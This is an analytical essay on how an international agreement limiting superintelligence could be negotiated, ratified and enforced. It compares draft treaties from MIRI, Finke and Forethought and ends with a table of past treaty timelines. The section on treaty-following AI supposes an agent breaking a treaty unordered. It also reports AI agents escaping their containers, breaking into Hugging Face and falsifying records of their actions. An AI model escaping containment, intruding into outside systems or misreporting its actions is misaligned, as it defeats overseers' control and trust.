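Decision costs rise steeply as the required share of votes approaches unanimity. If 51 members out of 100 are enough, the others can replace anyone who asks too much, but if all 100 must agree, each can demand the entire gain from the deal in return for consent. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block a change in the use of a property. Persuading 80 per cent of them is far easier than persuading them all.

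Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could severely harm them. For superintelligence, the effect of such a rule depends on what happens when a vote fails. It would protect the people at risk if nobody could build until states gave permission, but today anyone may build until states forbid it, so the rule would protect the builders instead. Someone who fears superintelligence should therefore want to require a large majority to permit building it and a much smaller one to ban it.

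The model also assumes that a majority can bind the minority, which a treaty cannot do, however few ratifications it needs.

### Ratifiers at home

Two governments that want a deal still need approval at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a negotiator at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. The negotiators agree on a text, which those at each home table can only accept or reject, because any amendment reopens the talks. Putnam calls all the texts that would win approval at home a country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

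Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections of AI data centres each must accept every year. Ratifiers in one country insist on at least 20, and those in the other will allow at most 50, so any number from 20 to 50 could pass. If the first country adopts a stricter ratification rule that raises its minimum to 40, any deal must fall between 40 and 50, which favours that country. But if the rule raises its minimum to 60, no deal is possible. A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of deals that a country's ratifiers would accept, is therefore an advantage in bargaining until it makes agreement impossible. The US Senate's two-thirds rule, which lets 34 senators block a treaty, has both effects. It also makes other governments wary, because a president may sincerely promise to join a treaty and then fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

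Domestic division can also help countries agree. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to free its oil prices. A minority in each government already wanted the policy but was losing the argument until foreigners demanded it. An AI agreement could work the same way if some officials and voters in both countries wanted to slow down for their own reasons. But if people at home disagree only about how hard to press the other side, division strengthens the hardliners.

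Putnam's definition of ratification includes any domestic consent that a deal needs in practice, so the model also covers states without free elections. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. AI companies could have similar power if inspectors depended on the companies' engineers. Win-sets can change, however. *The ratification premium*, a study of arms control, argues that dovish presidents can escape the constraints on them by making deals with other elites.

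### Veto players

A veto player is an actor who must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their aims diverge, and as each becomes more united internally. For example, a divided parliament can sometimes assemble a majority for a change that a disciplined party with the same average view would refuse.

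Adding a veto player does not always narrow the range of possible deals. In a simple model, AI rules lie on a scale of strictness where 0 is the present position of no limits, and each government accepts any rule that is closer to its ideal than 0 is. A government whose ideal is 4 will accept anything up to 8, and one whose ideal is 8 will accept anything up to 16, so both can accept rules up to 8. Adding a government whose ideal is 6 changes nothing, since it accepts everything the other two both accept. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". But adding a government whose ideal is 1 cuts the range by three-quarters, because it will accept nothing above 2.

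If the United States and China hold the most distant views on AI, most other countries' views may fall between theirs, and requiring those countries' consent need not weaken the terms. Requiring the consent of one more government that wants almost no limits would weaken them. Removing vetoes can have a large effect. Before 1987, each member government of the European Community had a veto in practice. Once they switched to qualified majority voting, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

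The theory identifies which changes are possible, but not how long they take. An absorbed government still has to send the treaty through its parliament. The starting point may also move. Tsebelis usually writes of the "status quo", but says "default solution" would be more accurate, because doing nothing can make matters worse. With AI, the default changes every few months. A government that thinks the default is getting worse will accept more and more treaty texts, while one that expects to win the race will accept fewer.

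### Holding out for better terms

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) explains why states can take longer to agree when they care about the future and expect a deal to last. States first have to choose among several possible deals, and then they have to keep the one they chose. The longer a deal will last, the more a state gains by holding out for better terms.

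In his model two states must choose between two deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Let x be the yearly value to the first state of the deal it prefers, and y the value to it of the other deal, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The second state gets whatever is left of the 1. Going without a deal costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and they discount the future at a yearly rate r. If agreement is not immediate, the average wait is:

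(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, getting one's way (x) is worth 1, giving in (y) is worth 0, going without a deal costs each state 5, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Measured against having no deal, getting one's way is then 20 per cent better than giving in. The average wait for agreement is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63 per cent. Halving the discount rate to 5 per cent doubles the average wait to two years. If the discount rate stays at 10 per cent but going without a deal costs each state only 1, the average wait is five years.

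These are the longest waits the model allows, and in other solutions one side may concede at once. The result is also less certain when negotiators can compromise, because some models with many possible compromises still predict long stand-offs while others predict immediate agreement.

On this theory a permanent treaty on superintelligence would be among the hardest to conclude, because its terms would matter indefinitely. An agreement that expired after two years would give each side less reason to hold out. The risk of being left out also discourages delay in talks among many states, but it would put little pressure on the United States or China, because an agreement without either would be worth much less. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, made a case for holding out in the Cold War. He argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output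 forever, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. A government that expects its rival to run short of advanced chips could reason in the same way about AI.

In the model, delay hurts both sides, but this may not be true of AI. A country that believes its lead grows every month expects to gain by waiting, so it has no reason to bargain seriously.

The model's account of cheating may also not apply to powerful AI. A deal holds if the discount rate multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating is no more than ln[(a + c) / (a − z)], where each year a state earns z by honouring the deal, earns a by cheating unnoticed, and loses c once both states have stopped cooperating. If z is 0.5, a is 2 and c is 1 for both states, and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the deal survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for almost seven years, because the victim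 can punish the cheat forever afterwards. But if a few months of secret training gave one country a decisive advantage, the other might have no effective way to punish it.

### Waiting for ratifications

Once the negotiators have a text, a simple calculation shows how much the rule for entry into force matters. Suppose that n states ratify independently, that each takes m years on average, and that a state which has not yet ratified is always equally likely to do so in the coming month. Fearon's states concede at a constant rate in the same way. With n states still to ratify, the first takes m/n years on average, the next m/(n − 1), and so on. The average wait for the k-th ratification is therefore:

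m × [1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)]

For 50 states with an average delay of four years, the waits are:

| Ratifications required | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Any 5 of the 50 | 5 months |
| Any 25 | 2 years 9 months |
| Any 40 | 6 years 3 months |
| Any 49 | 14 years |
| All 50 | 18 years |
| 2 particular states | 6 years |
| 5 particular states | Just over 9 years |

Waiting for the last state alone adds four years. A treaty also takes much longer if it needs five particular states rather than any five. The nuclear test ban has this slower kind of rule because it names 44 states that must ratify it. An AI treaty that had to include both the United States and China would too, however few other members it needed.

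In practice, states do not ratify independently. If 49 of the 50 do nothing until one leading country has ratified, the fifth ratification takes about four years and four months instead of five months. If two states each wait for the other, neither ever ratifies. But dependence can also speed up ratification. If an AI accident cut every state's average delay from four years to one, all 50 would ratify in four and a half years.

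Some states may also never ratify. If five of the 50 never do, the wait for any five ratifications rises only slightly, to just under six months, but a treaty that needs 46 never enters into force. Even if each state had only a 2 per cent chance of refusing for good, the chance that all 50 would eventually ratify is 36 per cent. Unanimity fails mainly because a few states refuse permanently.

### Agreements that must enforce themselves

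No world government exists to compel states to join a treaty or stay in it. Once a treaty is in force, its members can only threaten to stop cooperating themselves. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked when that threat is believable.

A version of his model with ten countries shows the difficulty. Cooperating costs a country 100 units, and each country that cooperates produces a benefit for each of the ten, including itself. If that benefit is 11 units, full cooperation gives each country 110 units at a cost of 100, a gain of 10. If one country left, the other nine would each receive only 99 units for the same cost, so they would stop cooperating too. The country that left would then lose its gain of 10, so all ten stay.

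Now suppose the benefit is 40. Full cooperation would earn each country 300. If one country leaves, the other nine still gain by cooperating, since each receives 360 at a cost of 100, while the country that left receives 360 at no cost. Others have the same reason to leave until only three members remain, because two alone would each receive 80 at a cost of 100. The three members gain 20 each, and the seven outsiders gain 120 each. In general, the number of members in the largest treaty that can hold together is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit, rounded down, plus one.

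A treaty can keep every country in only when there is little to gain from cooperation. When there is a lot to gain, few countries will join, or states will settle for shallow commitments. A strong habit of keeping promises hardly helps, because a state can still decline to make any. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* drew the practical lesson that a few countries can achieve a great deal together, as the four parties to the North Pacific fur seal treaty did.

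This is fairly good news for frontier AI while only a few countries can build it, but that number will grow as training becomes cheaper. Members can also put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and outsiders, and Barrett cites it as a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such mechanism. The makers of advanced chips could similarly refuse to supply countries outside an AI treaty.

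Barrett assumes that each additional member of a treaty adds at least as much benefit as the last, which suits pollution better than superintelligence. If one country could cause a disaster for everyone by continuing to build superintelligence, restraint by the others would achieve little. They would probably stop cooperating if a country left the treaty, so it could not benefit from their restraint. But this would deter a country from leaving only if it believed that continuing to build could cause the disaster.

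### The leader and the follower

The country ahead in a race may have the most to lose by stopping, and the country behind may suspect that an agreement to stop would keep it behind permanently. The table below illustrates this with invented scores, the leader's first. If neither stops, the leader will probably win, so the leader scores 6 and the follower 2. If both stop, each scores 5.

With verification, inspectors catch a country that cheats after it has gained a tenth of the advantage of racing alone, and the other country then resumes racing. With fear of disaster, both governments believe that each country that races adds a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would take 20 points from each side, so each country that races lowers both scores by 2 points.

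| | Neither | Verification only | Fear only | Verification and fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only the leader breaks the deal | 9, −1 | 6.3, 1.7 | 7, −3 | 2.5, −2.1 |
| Only the follower breaks the deal | −1, 9 | 5.3, 2.7 | −3, 7 | 1.5, −1.1 |
| Both race | 6, 2 | 6, 2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Likely result | Both race | Both race | Both race | Both can stop |

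With verification alone, the follower has no reason to cheat, since it gets 5 points by stopping and only 2.7 by cheating, but the leader still does better by racing. The follower could compensate the leader for stopping, perhaps by opening its markets. A concession worth 2 points would leave the leader with 7 and the follower with 3, which is better for each than racing or cheating. They would have to agree on the size of the concession, and Fearon's model gives some idea of how long that might take.

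Payment works only if the follower trusts the leader not to exploit its lead after the freeze. If the follower expects to be bullied, stopping may be worth only 1 to it, and no payment can satisfy both sides. Fearon traces this problem to states' inability to commit to not using a future advantage. The usual remedy is to answer each breach in kind, but this may fail because by then the victim is too weak to retaliate.

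Fear alone makes both governments want a deal, since each gets 5 if both stop and much less if both race. But this is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 7 by cheating while the other keeps its word, and does better by cheating whatever the other does. Adding verification makes it safe for each country to stop as long as the other stops too. Even a follower that values the freeze at only 1 would then accept it, because racing would leave it with −2. Each country will still race if it expects the other to, so they need a way to begin the freeze together.

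Verification can become unnecessary if both governments fear the catastrophe enough. If each country would lose 50 points in the catastrophe instead of 20, racing alone is worth only 4, and both prefer to stop even without inspectors. But if only the follower believes the loss would be this large, the follower stops and the leader keeps racing alone.

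## Draft agreements and how an international permit would work

Two rival governments can agree to stop racing if each can check on the other and both fear where the race would lead. Several researchers have drafted such agreements, but no government has adopted one. The drafts show that a procedure can be specified, but they are not evidence that states would accept it.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with commentary, as one way to carry out the ban that the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with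 Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions share most of their rules but set up different institutions, which changes who could refuse a permit.

### What the MIRI draft prohibits

Each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so the rules limit computing power, which inspectors can measure. Training takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, and with the same methods, more operations generally produce a more capable model.

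| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The state reports it in advance and needs approval |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the activity has an exemption |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited, with the same exception |

Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 operations in a week and 10^24 in two years. The upper limit was low even then. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24. Companies could keep running those models, but the draft treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

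A cap on computing would not work for long by itself. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that pace, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, faster AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. Scher and colleagues say that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no way to do without them.

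### Who would decide

The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft creates an agency with three organs, much like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party has one vote in the Conference, which meets at least once a year, sets policy, adopts the budget and elects members of the Executive Council. Five of the Council's 15 seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten go to states elected to two-year terms. The Council approves inspections and appoints a Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the technical rules.

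Scher and colleagues propose a smaller structure. Their Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body does the Secretariat's work. There is no Conference, only a review meeting every three years. They argue that fewer decision-makers can respond faster and that no agreement would work without these two countries. But the two governments could also amend the treaty without the other parties.

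In both versions, the Director-General may change the computing limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The 15-seat Council first seeks consensus for 24 hours, then decides by a majority of members present and voting. In the two-country version, both governments must agree. In the 15-seat version, every party must accept changes to the treaty itself, but an amendment recommended by the Council counts as accepted if no party objects within 90 days.

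Neither text specifies how many states, or which ones, must ratify the agreement before it enters into force. This is a large gap because one reluctant state can delay a treaty by many years.

### Inspection, outsiders and withdrawal

Within 120 days of the draft agreement taking effect, each party would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Inspectors could watch these sites with cameras, measure their power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Other inspectors would monitor chip factories to keep track of new chips. The draft also relies on spying by member states and on whistleblowers, to whom it promises asylum.

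A state that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A majority of the 15-seat Council can order one. In the two-country version, both members must consent, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely heavily on its own intelligence service, and the technical body must give both countries everything it learns.

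Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement would gain a couple of years. Under their draft agreement, members would therefore refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders, and could impose sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft justifies this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The legal basis is doubtful, because that article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hardly one in the ordinary sense. The target might also be a state that never joined the agreement and so had not broken it.

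Members may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Before leaving, they must surrender or disable their large groups of AI chips and their advanced chip-making equipment. They remain open to attack if they later try to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would have considerable drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, possibly for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments could abuse the monitoring. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and sketch smaller steps that might lead to it, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese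 leaders.

### One request to train a model above the limit

Suppose a Brazilian institute wants to use 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit, to train a model to read medical scans. Brazil has joined the agreement but has no seat on the Council. The institute needs an exemption, which both versions allow for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. Neither version specifies who applies, but presumably Brazil's government would.

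| Step | 15-seat version | Two-country version | Who can block or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Brazil asks the agency | Brazil asks the technical body | Brazil's government |
| Safety judgement | The Director-General must consider the activity safe | The same | The Director-General, who has no deadline |
| Council | Two-thirds must vote in favour | Either member may veto | Any six of the 15 members, if all vote; the United States or China |
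| Delivery of extra chips | 14 days' notice, and inspectors may watch | The same, and the technical body must approve | The agency or technical body |
| Start of training | The agency supervises | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing | The United States or China, again |
| During training | The agency may order a pause | The technical body may order a pause | The agency or technical body |

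Under the 15-seat version, an ordinary training run between 10^22 and 10^24 is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend its review any number of times. This rule does not cover exemptions, so the institute cannot train if the Director-General never answers Brazil's request. Six Council members could also prevent a vote by staying away, because ten must be present. The Conference does not vote on the request, but it elects ten of the Council's 15 members.

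In the two-country version, the institute must also open its code and its patients' scans to inspectors, and may use only training techniques on an approved list. The United States and China can each refuse the request at two points without having to give reasons. Brazil could start a dispute, but the Council that refused the request would rule on it.

The 15-seat version has two oddities that a lawyer would probably remove. Exempting one medical model requires two-thirds of the Council, but raising the limit for everyone requires only a simple majority, which could be six votes if only ten members attend. Also, if a state discovers and halts an illegal run, the run may resume with the agency's approval, and the text does not specify a vote for that approval. As written, the rules could therefore make it easier for a developer to resume an illegal run than to get permission beforehand.

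A company that wanted permission to build superintelligence could not get it under either version, because the first article forbids superintelligence whatever the Council thinks. States would have to amend or end the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest they might do so after years of success in alignment (giving AI systems the aims their makers intend), and once there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. These suggestions are in the commentary, but the articles set no such test and give no organ the job of deciding whether it has been met.

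### How the limits could end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, addresses this gap by examining how states could leave or end earlier agreements. Most of these limited weapons: the START treaty on nuclear arsenals, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The others were the Paris Agreement on climate change and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. None specifies a condition under which the treaty has achieved its purpose and can lapse. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early, and even such an exit can be disputed. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its departure.

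Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits on AI by four criteria. He ranks accuracy highest, meaning that a condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try hard to game it. Preservation of sovereignty comes second and means that a state can still act on a change of mind. Verifiability comes third and means that everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. Precedent comes last and means that something similar has worked before.

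| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium |
| A fixed period runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
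| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body sets the condition | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The condition people care about is better preparation, which is hard to define in a treaty. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system give harmful answers to ten questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the test opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Counting incidents is easier, but anyone who wanted the ban to continue could cause some, and a period without incidents under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

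Finke therefore recommends an agreement that lasts five years. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

This improves on the MIRI draft by giving someone the job of writing the test, and five years is short enough to discourage holding out for better terms. However, if talks fail, Finke's ban expires unless states agree to extend it, whereas the MIRI draft's ban continues until they agree to lift it. A government that expected to win the race could refuse every proposal for five years. Finke mentions that a chosen group of parties might be allowed to decide for all, but this would help only if that government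 were outside the group.

His plan also lets a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquiring enough chips to train a model at the limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build. With a longer notice period, members might still be bound when the outsider began training. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites required longer notice. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

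The four-month notice period depends on a limit far above MIRI's. Finke assumes that reaching the limit takes about as much computing as one large American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. An outsider that already had that many chips would need no new data centre, and four months' notice would be far too slow to keep members ahead of it. Short notice also helps a member that leaves to race, since the others have only four months to respond.

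### A multinational project to build advanced AI

A different design lets several governments build the technology together and forbids others to compete with them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member.

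Member governments would give consent by voting, with votes in proportion to their investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that stopped training frontier models would share 10 per cent, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what aims to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

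Anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model outside the project using more than 10^27 operations would need the project's approval, and would have to show that the model could do little to automate AI research. This approval is not on the list of major decisions, so a British company's request would apparently depend on the US government alone.

The voting rule is also weak because companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent and nobody else could cast those votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, slightly more than two-thirds. Only the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree would then restrain it on major decisions, and that requirement appears in the plan's summary but not in the draft treaty's voting rule.

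The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause either. The wider proposal relies instead on physical controls, which the treaty text does not mention. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that disable the data centres. The project would also split the encrypted model among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These controls are stronger than a right to withdraw by giving notice, provided they work against a system that may by then be able to defeat them. Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

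The model for this is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States and its allies signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress called for one. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. After 60 days of deadlock, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

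Intelsat's members reached agreement quickly partly because they postponed the hardest questions. The allies accepted weak terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position in later talks. With AGI, the lead could grow instead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government. The allies would then have to rely on the project's willingness to keep its promise to renegotiate. The best time for US allies to bargain is before AGI, while the United States still depends on Dutch machines and other foreign suppliers for its chips.

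Two other proposals would ask less of governments and would not require the United States and China to sign a binding treaty first. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* favours development within a framework set by a government, and argues that this is more practical than an Intelsat-style project if AGI is near. Trager proposes an international AI standards body modelled on those that coordinate financial regulation.

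### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes designing a state's AI agents to follow its instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For example, if a ministry told an agent to buy 5,000 AI chips through a front company, and the treaty required the state to declare them, the agent would refuse and carry on with its other work.

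The proposal addresses a problem that ordinary treaties do not have. An AI agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders because it expected the government to benefit. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach. Human officials sometimes refuse an illegal order, leak it, or fear punishment, and an AI agent might do none of these. If states could verify that each other's agents would obey the treaty, they might need fewer intrusive inspections.

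States consent in the usual way, by negotiating and joining the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that this gives the text more legitimacy than rules written by a private company, while conceding that outsiders may think a particular treaty unjust. The agents are tools and do not themselves consent. To withdraw, a state would have to leave the treaty and then retrain or replace its agents. If it could do that overnight, the other parties would have little assurance, but a slower process might keep the state bound in practice after its legal duty had ended. A shared lock that opened only when the notice period expired might avoid both problems.

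Such agents would make it easier to trust states that already have a powerful system, but would not authorise anyone to build one. Even that trust would depend on the agents reliably obeying, and AI agents have a poor record of this so far. In the spring of 2026, according to Trager, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from their containers, broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, and falsified records of what they had done. They knew that OpenAI would disapprove. Writing a rule into a treaty would not make an agent that knowingly breaks rules any more reliable.

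The designs place consent, and the power to take it back, in different hands:

| Design | Who gives consent | How they could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 15 seats | States by joining; two-thirds of the Council for an exemption | A state gives 12 months' notice and surrenders or disables its large AI clusters |
| MIRI draft, two countries | States by joining; the United States and China for an exemption | The same |
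| Multinational project | Member governments, with the United States decisive on most matters | No exit clause; physical switches and a later renegotiation |
| Treaty-following agents | The states that join the treaty | A state leaves the treaty and changes its agents |

### Power, outsiders and lost benefits

Critics can fairly object that all these designs concentrate a great deal of power. Under the MIRI draft, governments would monitor chips, training runs and researchers, and the 15-seat version even mentions tracking where former AI researchers are. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They also propose keeping the monitoring powers narrow and dividing them among countries. Their comparison is persuasive for people who think superintelligence is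 close, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

The multinational project excludes most of the world from its major decisions. Forethought regrets this, but considers a global democracy unfeasible and the loss fairly small. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while going on to include all eight billion multiplies it by less than a hundred. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger of dictatorship but a poor way to measure consent, since an Indian voter gains no say when Canadians have one. Forethought offers outsiders a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty, which they would have to take on trust.

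Enforcement against outsiders looks easier for AI than for many technologies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, pointed out in Persuasion in June 2026 that one company in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm. Satellites can also spot the largest data centres. He suggests in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Washington start with agreements between pairs of countries.

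Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a group of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A group of 100 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in about four months. The low limit provides some margin, though this shrinks as methods improve. A model trained with that much compute was not dangerous with the methods of 2025, and a run a hundred times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years.

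Scher and colleagues designed their draft to stop dangerous models before anyone trained them. They warned that if such a model already existed, states would also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive checks. According to Persuasion, Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need those extra controls from the start.

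Supporters of a ban can reduce the loss of benefits more easily than its other drawbacks. Existing models would keep running, and exemptions could let specialised medical or driving systems grow. Cures that needed a much more capable general system would still have to wait. Forethought's project would keep such cures possible, but only by building the systems that MIRI considers lethal. Finke's five-year term limits the loss if nothing goes wrong, but risks ending the protection too soon. How much the Brazilian institute loses under a ban would depend on how well the exemptions worked, and in the two-country version its scanner model would still need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector.

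## How long past treaties took and what made some faster

No permit can be issued under any of these designs until governments have agreed on a text and enough of them have ratified it. The table lists thirteen earlier attempts to control a dangerous technology or protect a shared resource, which give some idea of how long that takes. The first count of years runs from the start of formal negotiations, or from the proposal that led to the text, until the treaty took effect. The second starts from an earlier event that could reasonably be considered the beginning. For unfinished treaties, both counts run to December 2026.

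| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Years | Years from an earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for control of atomic energy | June 1946 | None | Never | – | – |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 | 11.1 (Baruch Plan, 1946) |
| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 | July 1963 | October 1963 | 4.9 | 9.5 (India's call for a halt to tests, 1954) |
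| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 4.5 | 11.4 (Irish proposal, 1958) |
| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | April 1982 | November 1994 | 21.0 | 27.0 (Maltese proposal, 1967) |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 | 7.0 (talks on an ozone convention, 1982) |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.4 | 25.0 (first US-Soviet strategic arms talks, 1969) |
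| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17.1 | About 29 (first discussions in Geneva, 1968) |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 32.9 so far | 72.7 so far (India's call, 1954) |
| Ottawa landmine ban | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2.4 | 3.4 (failed conference in Vienna, 1995) |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.9 | 8.9 (Bali climate conference, 2007) |
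| High Seas Treaty | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 7.4 | 21.6 (first UN discussions, 2004) |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | May 2025, without a key annex | Not in force | 4.8 so far | 5.7 so far (appeal by national leaders, 2021) |

Ten of the thirteen treaties took effect, after a median of 4.9 years. The median is a little over 11 years if counted from the earlier dates.

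In seven of the ten cases, negotiating the text took longer than ratification. The median wait between an agreed text and its entry into force was just over a year and a half. The Law of the Sea Convention was an exception. Its conference ran from 1973 to 1982, which The Commonwealth's *BBNJ Agreement* (2026) ranks among the longest negotiations in diplomatic history, and the convention then took another twelve years to enter into force, on 16 November 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). The ozone and landmines treaties, the fastest of the ten, were the other exceptions because their negotiators finished in under a year.

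### When the clock starts

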